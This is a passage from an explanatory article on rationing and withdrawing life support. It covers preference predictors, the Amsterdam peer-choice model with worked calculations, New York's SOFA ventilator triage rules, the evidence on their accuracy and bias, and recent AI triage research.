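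The doctor should then look for the evidence behind the prediction. If the model relied on an email in which Weiss refused long-term ventilation, Clara may not have known about it, or she may know that her mother wrote it in a bad week and later changed her mind. If nobody can trace the prediction to anything Weiss said or did, it is a poor reason to overrule her daughter.

Earp and colleagues see some benefit in such conflicts, because having to explain a disagreement may help a surrogate notice that her own needs or money worries are influencing her. They accept that this could add to her stress. Critics they cite fear that relatives will find a direct, numerical answer hard to resist and feel obliged to disprove it. Earp and colleagues reply that families already have to justify their views when they disagree with doctors, and that they could choose not to see the prediction. Clara would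 have to make that choice before she hears the number, because she can't disregard it afterward.

Patients and surrogates may want different people to make the final decision. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of predictors, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. Some also feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care. But Earp and colleagues cite research in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. They propose asking people in advance how much weight a prediction should have against their relatives' views. Their answers would settle the matter, but many people would probably skip the question, just as many don't complete advance directives.

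Without such an instruction, Clara would keep whatever authority the law already gives her. Ahmad proposes that any contested prediction should automatically go to ethics review. In Weiss's case, the team could also extend the time-limited trial by a few days while people look for better evidence. The same pause would make sense if Clara wanted to stop treatment and the model predicted that her mother would want to continue. The pause should have an end date, since Weiss may be receiving treatment she would have refused.

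A patient with no family has nobody to contradict the prediction. Earp and colleagues expect a potentially major benefit for these patients, who otherwise have nobody to represent their preferences. Moin thinks these are the patients wrong predictions would be most likely to harm, and nobody could measure how often that happened, because their true wishes would remain unknown. In England, the patient's independent advocate could at least ask what evidence the prediction was based on.

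## A Dutch system that shows how many colleagues would withdraw

The Dutch system, from Amsterdam, estimates what other doctors would choose for the patient, whereas preference predictors estimate what the patient would choose.

Doctors often disagree about withdrawing life support, so they have reason to want to know what their colleagues would do. Block and Nordenskjöld Syrous (2020) interviewed 19 intensive care specialists in Sweden for *Physician-related variability in end-of-life decisions*. Most thought the doctor's personality played a major role in these decisions, and they reported that one doctor could accept an outcome for a patient that another found unacceptable. A doctor on call at night may not know whether most colleagues would agree, and the family knows even less.

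Thoral and colleagues published the Amsterdam system in July 2026. It uses behavioural artificial intelligence technology (BAIT), a method that the Delft company Councyl sells. Some of the researchers work for Councyl or helped to found it. *Behavioural artificial intelligence technology for COVID-19 intensivist triage decisions* (de Metz, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) describes the group's earlier model, which concerned admission to intensive care during the pandemic. The group collected 1,000 decisions about invented COVID-19 patients from 40 doctors at the same two hospitals. The most influential factors included frailty, age, cognitive problems, the unit's spare capacity and the patient's own views on intensive care. The 2026 system applies the method to patients already on life support.

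### Twenty-five invented patients

A discrete choice experiment is a way to find out what people value without asking them directly. A railway company, for example, could ask passengers to choose between imaginary trains with different fares and travel times, then use their choices to work out how much they would pay for a faster journey. *BAIT* (Ten Broeke, Hulscher and colleagues, 2021) adapts the technique to medical decisions, partly because people find it very hard to explain how they reached a moral judgement.

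In Amsterdam, doctors from the two hospitals first agreed on twelve criteria. These were the patient's age, frailty, life expectancy before admission, current suffering, recent course and expected further stay in intensive care, five kinds of lasting impairment (heart, lungs, kidneys, brain and gut), and the values of the patient or family. Each criterion had two to four levels. Age, for example, could be 40, 55, 70 or 85. Because the levels allow 124,416 combinations, the researchers used software to pick those that would reveal the most about each criterion's weight, and removed any that made no medical sense.

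The researchers invited 75 intensivists (intensive care specialists) and fellows (doctors training in the specialty). Thirty-six completed the experiment (26 intensivists and 10 fellows). For each of 25 patients, each participant chose whether to continue treatment, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it.

Thoral and colleagues made several changes in response to a pilot with 23 doctors. They replaced the few paragraphs describing each patient with a plain list of criteria. They also cut the options for recording the patient's values from three to two. In the pilot, the patient and family could find the expected limitations acceptable, find only some of them acceptable, or find them unacceptable. The final version offers only "possibly acceptable" and "most likely unacceptable", so a doctor can't enter the wishes of a patient who has clearly said that she would accept the disability.

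### From choices to percentages

The researchers turned the 900 choices into a formula known as a multinomial logit model. It gives each option a score, and options with higher scores attract more doctors. Withdrawal always scores zero. The scores for continuing (C) and for a trial (T) each start from a fixed number, and each criterion then adds or subtracts something. The predicted share of doctors who would continue is:

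exp(C) ÷ (exp(C) + exp(T) + 1)

Here exp(C) means 2.718 raised to the power C, which turns any score into a positive number. The numerator is exp(T) for the share who would choose a trial and 1 for the share who would withdraw, because withdrawal has a score of 0 and exp(0) is 1. A computer adjusts the weights until the formula gives the doctors' actual choices the highest possible probability.

Take a man of 70 who isn't improving. His frailty score was 3–4 at admission, and his other illnesses gave him one to five years to live. If he survives, his doctors expect mild heart trouble, moderate lung impairment and moderate neurological impairment, which means that he could walk but might need some help. All the other criteria are at their lowest level, so he is suffering little and would possibly accept the disability. Using the published weights, his scores are:

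| Criterion | This patient | Continue (C) | Trial (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting number | | 7.280 | 3.550 |
| Recent course | No improvement | +1.250 | +0.282 |
| Age | 70, two steps above 40 | −3.700 | −1.942 |
| Frailty | 3–4 | −1.080 | −0.320 |
| Earlier life expectancy | 1–5 years | +0.487 | +0.341 |
| Heart | Mild impairment | −0.849 | −0.218 |
| Lungs | Moderate impairment | −1.330 | −0.396 |
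| Brain | Moderate impairment | −0.700 | −0.259 |
| **Total** | | **1.358** | **1.038** |

Exp(1.358) is 3.89 and exp(1.038) is 2.82. With the 1 for withdrawal, they add up to 7.71. The formula therefore predicts that 50% of the doctors would continue (3.89 ÷ 7.71), 37% would choose a trial and 13% would withdraw.

If his wife says he would most likely find the disability unacceptable, and nothing else changes, the score for continuing falls by 3.28 to −1.922 and the score for a trial falls by 1.94 to −0.902. Their exponentials are 0.146 and 0.406, and adding 1 for withdrawal gives a total of 1.552. Dividing each by the total shows that 9% would continue, 26% would choose a trial and 64% would withdraw.

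The same arithmetic gives the effect of changing any other criterion. Each row below changes one thing about the original patient.

| Change | Continue | Trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 37% | 13% |
| Disability most likely unacceptable | 9% | 26% | 64% |
| Aged 85 | 23% | 40% | 37% |
| Severe lung impairment | 26% | 48% | 25% |
| Months more in intensive care, not weeks | 50% | 36% | 14% |

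The lung impairment entered into the system is the treating doctor's forecast. If the doctor is too pessimistic and enters "severe" instead of "moderate", the share of colleagues who would withdraw nearly doubles, and the doctor may take this as confirmation of the forecast.

Lecture notes from the University of Chicago (2023) derive the formula from the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that adding or removing an option doesn't change the odds between the others. If a hospital didn't offer trials, the formula would split the 37% who wanted one in the same proportion as everyone else, with 80% continuing and 20% withdrawing. Real doctors may not divide that way, since those who ask for a trial are probably the ones with doubts. Thoral and colleagues suggest changing the options for countries that restrict withdrawal. That would need a new experiment in those countries,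 because removing an option from the Dutch version would give unreliable numbers.

### How good the forecast is

McFadden's rho-squared, a common measure of fit for such models, is 0 if the formula does no better than guessing and 1 if it predicts every choice with certainty. The Amsterdam model scored 0.25, which Thoral and colleagues call good. On average (a geometric mean), it gave the option each doctor actually chose a probability of about 45%, compared with 33% for a random guess. The model falls short of perfect prediction partly because doctors really do disagree, and a formula should reflect that disagreement and can't remove it. But the researchers measured the fit on the same choices they used to find the weights, so the model would probably do somewhat worse on new cases.

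A figure such as 64% is an estimate based on uncertain weights, but it also looks like a count, as if 23 of the 36 doctors had considered this man and voted to withdraw. The doctors may never have seen him. The plausible range for the weight of the patient's values on continuing is −4.17 to −2.39. Across that range, with everything else held fixed, the share who would continue could be from 4% to 20%. Thoral and colleagues describe percentages and colours on the screen but no margin of error.

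### What moved the doctors

Age had the largest effect. Going from age 40 to 85 lowers the score for continuing by 5.55, while an unacceptable disability lowers it by 3.28. This ranking depends on the range of ages in the experiment, and a single step of 15 years counts for less than the patient's values. Age counts in addition to frailty, earlier life expectancy and expected impairments, which the formula includes separately. Thoral and colleagues had expected frailty to matter more. They suggest that doctors may use frailty to decide whom to admit and age to decide how long to continue. Alternatively, doctors may have used age to estimate the patient's chance of survival, which the cases didn't state. In either case, a doctor who follows the percentage gives age the same extra weight, perhaps without having decided that it should count that much.

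The expected length of stay had no detectable effect, although doctors in the planning sessions had said it would matter. This favours the method, since rules based on what doctors said would have included length of stay. The doctors may have ignored it because they know that such forecasts are poor, as Thoral and colleagues suggest, or because "a couple of months" means little without a diagnosis. With 900 choices, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

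Choices didn't differ significantly between the two hospitals, but they did between fellows and intensivists. Frailty was the only criterion on which the two groups clearly differed, and fellows gave it more weight. In the separate formulas for the two groups, raising the 70-year-old's frailty from 3–4 to 5–6 lowers the share who would continue from 45% to 30% among intensivists and from 47% to 12% among fellows. Only ten fellows took part, so their figures are rough. A senior doctor who reads the combined percentage as the opinion of experienced colleagues should still know that trainees made more than a quarter of the choices.

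The prediction can depend heavily on which experts the model is based on. *Do Treatment Choices by Artificial Intelligence Correspond to Reality?* (Verhoeven, Mulia and colleagues, 2025) tested BAIT models for premature babies with necrotising enterocolitis, a severe bowel disease. The models predict how many experts would advise surgery and how many would advise comfort care. For 20 babies who had received comfort care in Groningen, the model based on the hospital's own experts typically predicted that 46% would have advised surgery. The model based on experts from across the country predicted 68%. A doctor who saw the local figure would have felt supported in choosing comfort care, while the national figure might have prompted another discussion.

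### Whether showing the percentage is advice

After the doctor has filled in the criteria, the screen shows the predicted share of peers who would withdraw life support, without recommending a course. It colours each criterion green if it favours continuing and red if it favours withdrawal. Thoral and colleagues accept that the system may reinforce majority opinions, but say that showing a percentage instead of a recommendation partly prevents this. Ten Broeke and colleagues make a similar distinction between a guideline, which covers what an expert "should" do, and BAIT, which predicts what a group of experts "would" do.

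A system that printed only "continue" for the 70-year-old would hide that half of the doctors would have done something else. With the percentages, his doctor can see that colleagues would disagree, which is a good reason to ask one of them. A doctor about to withdraw treatment would see that only 13% of them would do the same, and might wait.

But the researchers also hope that the technology will help to standardise these decisions. It can do that only if some doctors change their minds after seeing what percentage of their colleagues would withdraw life support. If the percentage does reduce variation, it is working as advice, even if it isn't labelled that way.

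Thoral and colleagues didn't test whether the system affects real decisions, so the size of any effect is unknown. Research on other decisions suggests it could be small. *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* (Tang, Rhodes and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 116 trials of methods that tell health workers what others do or approve of. It treats comparison with peers as an established technique for changing behaviour. Peer comparison alone had a very small average effect, about a twentieth of a standard deviation, but the effect was several times larger in the few trials that combined it with a prompt. Those trials mostly encouraged practices that experts already recommended, whereas for most patients like the 70-year-old there is no agreed right answer.

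Evidence from end-of-life care is weaker. *Influence of Peer Physicians on Intensity of End-of-Life Care for Cancer Decedents* (2019) covers 185,947 American cancer patients. For every extra $1,000 that a doctor's peers spent on patients in the last month of life, the doctor spent $83 more on their own patients a year later. Peer influence might not explain all of this, because doctors who work together may also share hospitals and have similar patients. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which a computer's suggestion changed the doses that intensive care doctors chose, but information about other doctors' doses had no significant effect. The Amsterdam percentage is a computer's prediction about other doctors, so it is hard to know which of these two findings applies.

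Adding a cut-off also turns a percentage into advice. To measure their models' accuracy against real decisions, Verhoeven and colleagues counted any result below a cut-off as advice for comfort care. The cut-off that best matched practice was 76% for the Groningen version and 89% for the national one. One baby scored 87.8% on the national version, so a prediction that nearly nine in ten experts would advise surgery counted as advice against it. The researchers didn't set these cut-offs as rules for the ward, but a hospital could easily do so, for example by asking doctors to explain themselves whenever they want to continue treatment and more than 80% of their peers would withdraw it.

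The professional standard in Dutch law adds to the pressure to follow the majority. A doctor who continues treatment when the system predicts that a large majority of colleagues would withdraw it might worry about having to defend that choice later, while one who withdraws with the majority might feel safe without having thought very hard.

So the system does in effect recommend, even though it never names a preferred option. It can't write an order or control a ventilator. The doctor has to enter the criteria by hand, read the result and then act separately. These steps, more than the wording on the screen, keep the system from enacting a withdrawal. If a later version took the criteria from the patient's record and opened a withdrawal form when the majority was large enough, it would move towards enacting, even if it still showed only a percentage.

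Ten Broeke and colleagues suggest research on updating such systems with every real decision. This could make majorities grow even when nobody has learned anything new about the patients. Suppose that 64 of 100 doctors would withdraw, and that a quarter of the other 36 go along with them after seeing the figure. Now 73 withdraw. If the system learns from those decisions and a quarter of the remaining 27 also go along, the figure rises to 80. A mortality model that learns from deaths after withdrawal has much the same problem. Keeping the original choices, which doctors made without seeing each other's answers, would avoid the growth.

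A doctor might also count the patient's wishes twice. He might read that 64% would withdraw, then hear from the man's wife that her husband wouldn't accept the disability, and treat these as two separate reasons to stop. But the 64% already takes her statement into account, and without it the figure was 13%. If the screen showed both numbers side by side, the doctor could see that the decision depends almost entirely on what the patient would accept, and that another conversation with the wife would be more useful than another colleague's opinion. It would also help if doctors had to record their own view before seeing any percentage. Thoral and colleagues don't describe either feature.

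### What the percentage leaves out

The invented patients had no diagnosis, because naming one would have tied the results to a single disease, but a real doctor always considers the diagnosis. A patient with pneumonia and one with a brain haemorrhage could match on all twelve criteria and still have very different chances of improving over the next week. The doctors in the experiment also didn't have to face a patient's family or live with the consequences of their decisions.

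In the newborn study, at least one version of the model disagreed with the real decision in 9 of 40 cases, and in six of these the doctors had done what the parents wanted. The parents' wishes seem to have counted for more on the ward than in the experiment. In three of the six, both versions pointed to comfort care, but the parents favoured surgery and the surgeons operated. Two of the babies died, and the third had normal cognitive development at the age of two. A doctor who had treated the model's output as the answer would not have operated, though a single survivor doesn't prove the model wrong.

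Each case in the Amsterdam experiment also describes a single moment, whereas doctors watch a patient for days and change their minds. On day five, her doctor could enter Anna Weiss, the invented patient with chronic lung disease, as 85 (the nearest age available), with a frailty score of 3–4, no improvement, an earlier life expectancy of one to five years, severe lung damage, permanent dialysis and a need for help with walking. With the remaining criteria at their lowest level, the formula predicts that 65% would withdraw, 29% would choose a one-week trial and 6% would continue. But the form has no place to record that she has just completed a trial, so the 29% may include doctors who would withdraw if they knew.

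The doctor also has to choose one of the two settings for values, based on what Weiss's daughter Clara remembers of a remark her mother made in passing about a neighbour in a nursing home. If the doctor chooses "most likely unacceptable" for the disability, the share of colleagues who would withdraw rises from 65% to 94%. That nearly unanimous support would depend on how one doctor interpreted the remark.

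The experiment also left out staffing, pressure on beds, religion, earlier family meetings and doctors' experience of being sued, all of which affect real decisions. Leaving some of these out may be an advantage, because choices made without thinking about the next patient who needs the bed are a better guide to what doctors believe is right for this one. However, the system can show that 9% of doctors disagree, but not why. A colleague who disagrees in a meeting can explain their reasons, and may persuade others by pointing out something important they had missed.

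Patients and families weren't among the people making the choices, so the percentage of doctors who would withdraw treatment is a poor guide to what the patient would want. Thoral and colleagues note that the general public was more likely than doctors and nurses to choose withdrawal in similar experiments, and they recommend testing their model with the public and with patient groups. In the Australian research they cite, the difference depended on the patient's outlook. *Intensive care doctors and nurses personal preferences for Intensive Care* (Anstey, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) asked 980 intensive care staff what they would want for themselves and compared their answers with a survey of the public. Members of the public were readier than staff to stop treatment when the outlook was fairly good, but less ready when it was poor. A high risk of needing residential care multiplied the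 odds of stopping by about six among staff and by about two among the public.

If Dutch doctors and patients differ in the same way, the percentage would overstate the case for withdrawal in patients like Weiss, who face life in a nursing home. The comparison is uncertain because the Amsterdam doctors were choosing for a patient, not themselves. A second column showing the choices of older people or former intensive care patients would give Clara and the doctor something more useful to discuss, though it would still describe what strangers want.

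## Scoring rules for taking ventilators away in a shortage

So far, the reasons for stopping life support have depended on what it could still do for the patient and whether she would want it. A shortage adds another reason, which is that someone else needs the machine. Suppose Anna Weiss is on the hospital's last ventilator and a man in the emergency department will die without one. Her doctors might take it from her even though she could still recover on it and her daughter Clara wants to continue. Their only justification would be that more people would survive, since they couldn't appeal to futility, her wishes or her best interests.

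American states prepare for shortages with crisis standards of care, plans for rationing treatment when a disaster prevents hospitals from providing their usual care. The plans generally prioritize the patients most likely to survive, but they differ on whether a hospital may take a ventilator away from a patient. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2023) contrast Maryland's plan, which has no procedure for doing so, with New York's, which has an explicit one.

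### New York's three steps

The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law wrote its *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) for a severe influenza pandemic, but they apply to everyone in hospital who needs a ventilator, whatever the illness. Hospitals follow them voluntarily. The treating doctor examines the patient and sends the results to a triage officer or committee, who has no contact with the patient and decides who gets a ventilator, so that no doctor has to choose between their own patient and someone else's.

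First, the officer excludes patients with conditions that would kill them almost immediately even with full treatment, such as a cardiac arrest that doesn't respond to resuscitation. The last item on the list of exclusions covers any other condition that is as deadly.

The next step is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives 0 to 4 points for each of six measures: oxygen in the blood, platelets (which help blood to clot), bilirubin (a sign of liver trouble), blood pressure, consciousness and creatinine (a sign of kidney trouble). A total of 0 is normal and 24 is the worst. The officer assigns each patient a colour based on the total. Red patients have the first claim on a ventilator, yellow patients get one if any are left, and blue patients get none while the shortage lasts. Green patients don't need a ventilator.

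The third step is to repeat the score after 48 and 120 hours on the ventilator, then every 48 hours. The main consideration at this step is whether the score has fallen.

| | At the start | At 48 hours | At 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 or less, or one failing organ | 11 or less, and lower than before | 7 or less, and at least 3 points lower |
| Yellow | 8–11 | 7 or less, unchanged | 7 or less, and 1 or 2 points lower |
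| Blue | Above 11 | Above 11, or 8–11 and unchanged | Above 11, or 7 or less and unchanged |

A blue patient keeps the ventilator if nobody eligible is waiting. When a red patient arrives and no ventilator is free, the officer takes one from a blue patient, or from a yellow patient if there are no blue ones. The officer may not compare patients within a colour, so a lottery picks among them. Nobody loses a ventilator between assessments unless they develop an excluding condition, and red patients never lose theirs to a newcomer. Patients who come off the ventilator get comfort care and other treatment, such as oxygen by another route.

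The guidelines call this a time trial, but it differs from the time-limited trial that Clara agreed to. Doctors should tell her at the outset that the ventilator is provisional, but they don't need her consent to remove it, and the first test comes after two days instead of five. Before the removal, she can appeal only on procedural grounds, for example because the officer overlooked part of the clinical data.

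### Two patients at 48 hours

Paul Reed, another invented patient, is 50 and went onto a ventilator at the same time as Weiss. Their scores are:

| | Weiss, start | Weiss, 48 hours | Reed, start | Reed, 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Platelets | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bilirubin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood pressure | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Consciousness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Creatinine | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
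| **Total** | **9** | **9** | **9** | **8** |

Weiss and Reed both began as yellow. Weiss's score hasn't changed, so she is now blue. Reed's has fallen by a point, so he is red. Another red patient, a woman with a score of 6, arrives, and the officer gives her Weiss's ventilator.

Reed keeps his ventilator because his platelet count rose from 145 to 155 (thousand per microlitre), crossing the threshold of 150, though his lungs are no better. Weiss's lungs, the organs the ventilator supports, have improved, but her kidneys have got worse. According to the guidelines, a score of 5 doesn't mean a lower risk of death than a score of 6, yet at reassessment a single point can decide who lives. Under the text of the guidelines, red patients must also show "significant improvement" at 48 hours, while the chart requires only a lower score. An officer who followed the text might not count Reed as red.

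### How well the score predicted death

Jean-Louis Vincent and the other creators of SOFA wrote in the 1990s that it was "designed not to predict outcome but to describe a sequence of complications". Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues (2024), in *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, quote this warning and test the score on 2,648 people in hospital with COVID-19, the disease that threatened to cause a ventilator shortage. SOFA's discrimination, the pairwise measure used earlier for Epic's index, was 68%, compared with 80% for age alone. SOFA had worked tolerably for 75,601 intensive care patients from before the pandemic, at 74% compared with 63% for age.

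SOFA did worse still among patients who all needed life support. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,660 such patients at 22 hospitals in the American Midwest, 90% of them with COVID-19. In the hospitals held out for testing, the same measure was 54% for SOFA and 51% for New York's three starting tiers, where chance gives 50%. Adding age raised it to 62%. SOFA implied death rates of 13% for patients under 40 and 14% for those over 80, but the actual rates were 5% and 31%.

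*Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* reports a better figure, 88% for 320 COVID-19 patients in Detroit, but only 111 of them were on ventilators, and telling the mildly ill from the dying is easier than ranking people who are all in danger. Repeating the score also helps. In *Serial SOFA‐score trends in ICU‐admitted COVID‐19 patients*, the figure was 57% for the first score and 77% for the average over the stay. That supports New York's idea of reassessing patients, though the average includes scores from later days, which an officer wouldn't have at 48 hours.

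New York's timetable was the bigger problem. Walsh, Pradhan and colleagues (2022), in *How Common SOFA and Ventilator Time Trial Criteria Would Have Performed*, retrospectively applied the rule to 884 COVID-19 patients in New York City. All of them had received a ventilator, so the researchers could see what happened to those who would have lost theirs under the rule.

| Assessment | Patients assessed | Coded blue | Blue patients who in fact survived |
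|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 884 | 121 | 26% |
| Day 2 | 678 | 404 | 34% |
| Day 5 | 226 | 162 | 46% |
| Day 7 | 56 | 49 | 69% |

Altogether, 742 patients would have gone without a ventilator or lost one, and 280 of them (38%) actually survived. Survival in the whole group was 41%, so the rule barely distinguished patients who would live from those who would die. The later it removed patients, the more often it was wrong, probably because lungs damaged by COVID-19 heal slowly and the rule requires steady improvement. Moving the first reassessment from day 2 to day 5 increased the number of simulated survivors by about half.

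The simulation took every blue patient off the ventilator, whereas the real rule does this only when a red patient is waiting, so 280 deaths is an overestimate for most shortages. It also left out the people who would have received the freed ventilators. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) simulated both groups, using 3,707 admissions in Rochester, New York, with one ventilator for every two patients. New York's tiers saved about 13 more lives per thousand patients than a lottery would have, and ranking by age saved 29 more. The tiers gained little over a lottery partly because 86% of the patients started in the top tier, where a lottery decides anyway. The study did not model reassessment, so it does not show whether taking ventilators back would have saved anyone.

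Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations because the rules were hardly ever used. Walsh and colleagues know of one documented case of rationing under New York's exclusion criteria during the city's first wave. Alaska and Idaho did activate plans that permitted ventilator rationing.

### Errors that differ by race

Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, examined 111,885 intensive care stays from 2014 and 2015. In New York's top tier, 4.0% of Black patients died, compared with 5.1% of white patients, so the score overstated how sick Black patients were. Creatinine is one likely reason, because Black patients have higher average levels than white patients with the same kidney function.

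The researchers then raised the cut-off for Black patients until the two groups' death rates matched, which took two points. In a shortage so severe that only the top tier got treatment, New York's cut-offs would have wrongly placed Black patients below that tier in 1,501 stays, or 9.0% of the total. Pennsylvania's stricter cut-off would have done so in 15.6%, and Maryland's looser one in 6.5%.

The pandemic data are less consistent. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* found scores of 6 or more in 19% of Black and 13% of white COVID-19 patients, without significantly higher mortality among the Black patients. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care* found no link between race and priority in two hospitals. Miller and colleagues object that equal shares in each tier prove little, since a group could still be more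 likely to survive than its tier suggests. But Herington and colleagues did look at survival, in Rochester, and found that New York's rule saved similar numbers of lives in each group. The bias probably exists in many hospitals, but its size depends on who the patients are and where the plan sets its cutoffs.

In spring 2020, six Boston hospitals scored their intensive care patients in case they had to ration care, though they never did. Riviello, Dechen and colleagues (2022) report in *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* that 12 of 79 Black patients (15.2%) were in the lowest priority group, compared with 34 of the 419 other patients (8.1%). Massachusetts had already revised its plan within two weeks of publishing it, after advocates pointed out that lowering patients' priority for chronic illnesses would hurt minorities and disabled people.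 The state asked doctors to estimate life expectancy instead. Colorado later changed its version of SOFA to reduce the effect of creatinine.

### Disability complaints

The Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces federal laws against discrimination in health care. In March 2020, after complaints from disability groups, it warned hospitals that these laws still applied. Alabama was the first state to drop its plan. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *HHS-OCR Complaint of Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program*, the state withdrew its ventilator policy on 8 April and later issued new guidelines with protections against discrimination. HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020) describes the old policy as allegedly discriminating by age as well as disability.

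Pennsylvania followed a week later. Its plan had listed impairments that would lower a person's priority, as Bloomberg Law's *Pennsylvania Reverses Guidance on Disability Care During Covid-19* (2020) reported. Tennessee revised its plan in June. By August, when Utah did the same, the office had reached seven settlements over pandemic discrimination, according to HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020).

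A score can disadvantage disabled people even if it doesn't list any diagnoses. SOFA measures consciousness on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which gives up to five points for speech. A fully alert woman who has never been able to speak gets 11 out of 15, which adds two points to her SOFA score. If her other organs score 6 in total, those two points move her from red to yellow because of a disability that may not affect whether she survives. The Arc, an American disability organisation, describes a settlement that required hospitals to adjust their assessment tools for such cases.

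The same settlement banned staff from giving a patient's personal ventilator to someone else. New York's 2015 guidelines exempt people who use ventilators at home until they come to hospital, and then treat them like every other patient. Under those guidelines, someone who went to hospital with a broken leg could have lost the ventilator that keeps them alive.

Whether to count age is harder to settle. Hermsen and colleagues say that many states removed it from their plans because of the office's guidance. Their formula treats each year of age as equal to 0.26 SOFA points, so the 32 years between Weiss and Reed would add about 8 points to Weiss's score and outweigh everything in the table above. They argue that including age would save more lives and reduce the racial error, since Black patients tend to become critically ill younger. New York's task force rejected age as discriminatory, except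 that a child may be given priority over an adult in a tie. The Network for Public Health Law's *CSC Legal Issues Underlying Key Decisions Regarding Scarce Resources* (2021) quotes federal guidance that allows age as one factor in an individual assessment. A doctor may therefore consider Weiss's age, but a table that automatically penalized her for it would be open to challenge.

### What is left for the triage officer

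By choosing the score, the cut-offs and the timetable in 2015, the task force made most of the judgement that Weiss should lose her ventilator. Her own doctor also contributed, for instance by deciding how to score her consciousness while she was sedated. The officer who takes the ventilator reads a chart and perhaps runs a lottery, but doesn't judge whether she should lose it.

Hospitals have already automated much of this. Herington and colleagues report that a system in Rochester pulled data from patients' records every 30 minutes, and the record software calculated SOFA scores. If the same software turned a blue code into a withdrawal order for someone to sign, it would reach level four of the five described at the start, and building it would not require machine learning.

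Still, the chart has no category for a patient who scores 8 to 11 at 120 hours. Walsh and colleagues chose blue, which would have meant taking ventilators away from 61 patients, 41% of whom actually survived. Hospitals also usually count missing tests as normal, so if nobody measured a patient's bilirubin on the first day and it is raised on the third, she seems to have got worse when she may not have. An officer can catch this by looking at the underlying results, but not from the totals alone.

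There are good reasons to leave the officer little discretion. Without a rule, who dies in a shortage would depend on the habits of each intensive care unit. A published rule applies to Weiss in the same way in every hospital, whether or not she is rich, likeable or related to a surgeon. The public can argue about it beforehand, as New Yorkers did in 13 focus groups in 2011. The rule also spares her doctor from having to abandon her for someone else's patient. The Center for HIV Law and Policy adds that clear criteria protect staff from lawsuits, though New York's task force warned that a court might not accept the guidelines as a defence.

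However, a rule can't take into account that Weiss's lungs are recovering. Its errors also reach more people. If one doctor gives up on COVID-19 patients after two days, a colleague may do better, but a statewide rule with the same fault would affect every doctor's patients. The guidelines call for data collection during the pandemic so that experts can correct them, but self-fulfilling prophecies would hide this kind of error in the data. Walsh and colleagues could detect it only because nobody had followed the rule.

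Waiting is the usual remedy for a doubtful withdrawal, but it doesn't work here because the woman with the score of 6 may die if the officer gives Weiss another two days. An officer with broad freedom to spare patients would in practice be choosing who dies in their place, on grounds nobody has agreed to. It seems better to limit the officer to checking the data, filling gaps in the rule openly, and reporting results that look wrong. Some hospitals add a second check. AHMC Healthcare's *Crisis Care Continuum Guidelines* (2021) require a committee to review every assessment that might lead to taking life-sustaining treatment from one patient for another. New York also checks all cases, but only afterwards.

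### AI tools for triage

Most recent AI work on triage concerns people arriving at hospital. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, a systematic review from October 2026, covers tools that sort patients by urgency in emergency and acute care. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) tested language models on the same task and found bias. The Dutch COVID-19 model mentioned earlier also covered only admission.

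Other tools predict death in intensive care. *Artificial intelligence in respiratory medicine*, a June 2026 review, names COVID-TriageAI and ARDS-CDSS and reports that such systems discriminate up to 20% better than SOFA. A 20% improvement on the 54% in Hermsen and colleagues' test hospitals would give about 65%, only slightly better than adding the patient's age. A more accurate forecast would help, but it wouldn't settle whether a hospital may take a ventilator from someone who is using it.

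Researchers have also asked language models about the ethics. In *Simulating Ethics* (2025), panels of AI personas debated which rule an English health system should adopt if it had 58 patients and 32 ventilators. Every option left allocation and reassessment to an independent committee, so the models advised on the rule, not on individual patients. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that language models' judgments of moral responsibility are much like people's, but the models exclude those judgments when choosing who gets scarce treatment, and do so more firmly with longer reasoning. New York's task force also excluded social criteria from its guidelines, but it did so openly, while a hospital that relied on a language model might adopt the same position without knowing it.

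None of these tools from 2025 and 2026 covers withdrawal from a particular patient. The nearest recent work, *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), describes a platform for testing rules that people wrote. The platform runs eight strategies, including New York's and a lottery, on data from 2,365 patients in New York City's first wave, and simulates who gets a ventilator and who later loses it. The team hasn't yet published the outcomes.

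The older AI system by Li and colleagues does cover withdrawal, but it exists only in simulation. It learns by trial and error, gaining a point for each patient who leaves hospital alive and losing one for each death, with a penalty if the racial mix of patients on ventilators drifts from the mix of those who need them. Each day it estimates how much every patient would add to the total score with a ventilator and without one, and gives ventilators to the patients with the largest difference. In the main version, patients who already have a ventilator keep it, and only newcomers compete for the rest. In an appendix, the researchers let the program reassign every ventilator daily.

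The two versions differ by one constraint, which a hospital could switch off without retraining its staff or changing what they see on the screen. New York took years of public consultation to decide that a patient like Weiss could lose her ventilator to another patient, but a hospital using a program like this could make the same decision by changing a setting.

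## Language models given intensive care records

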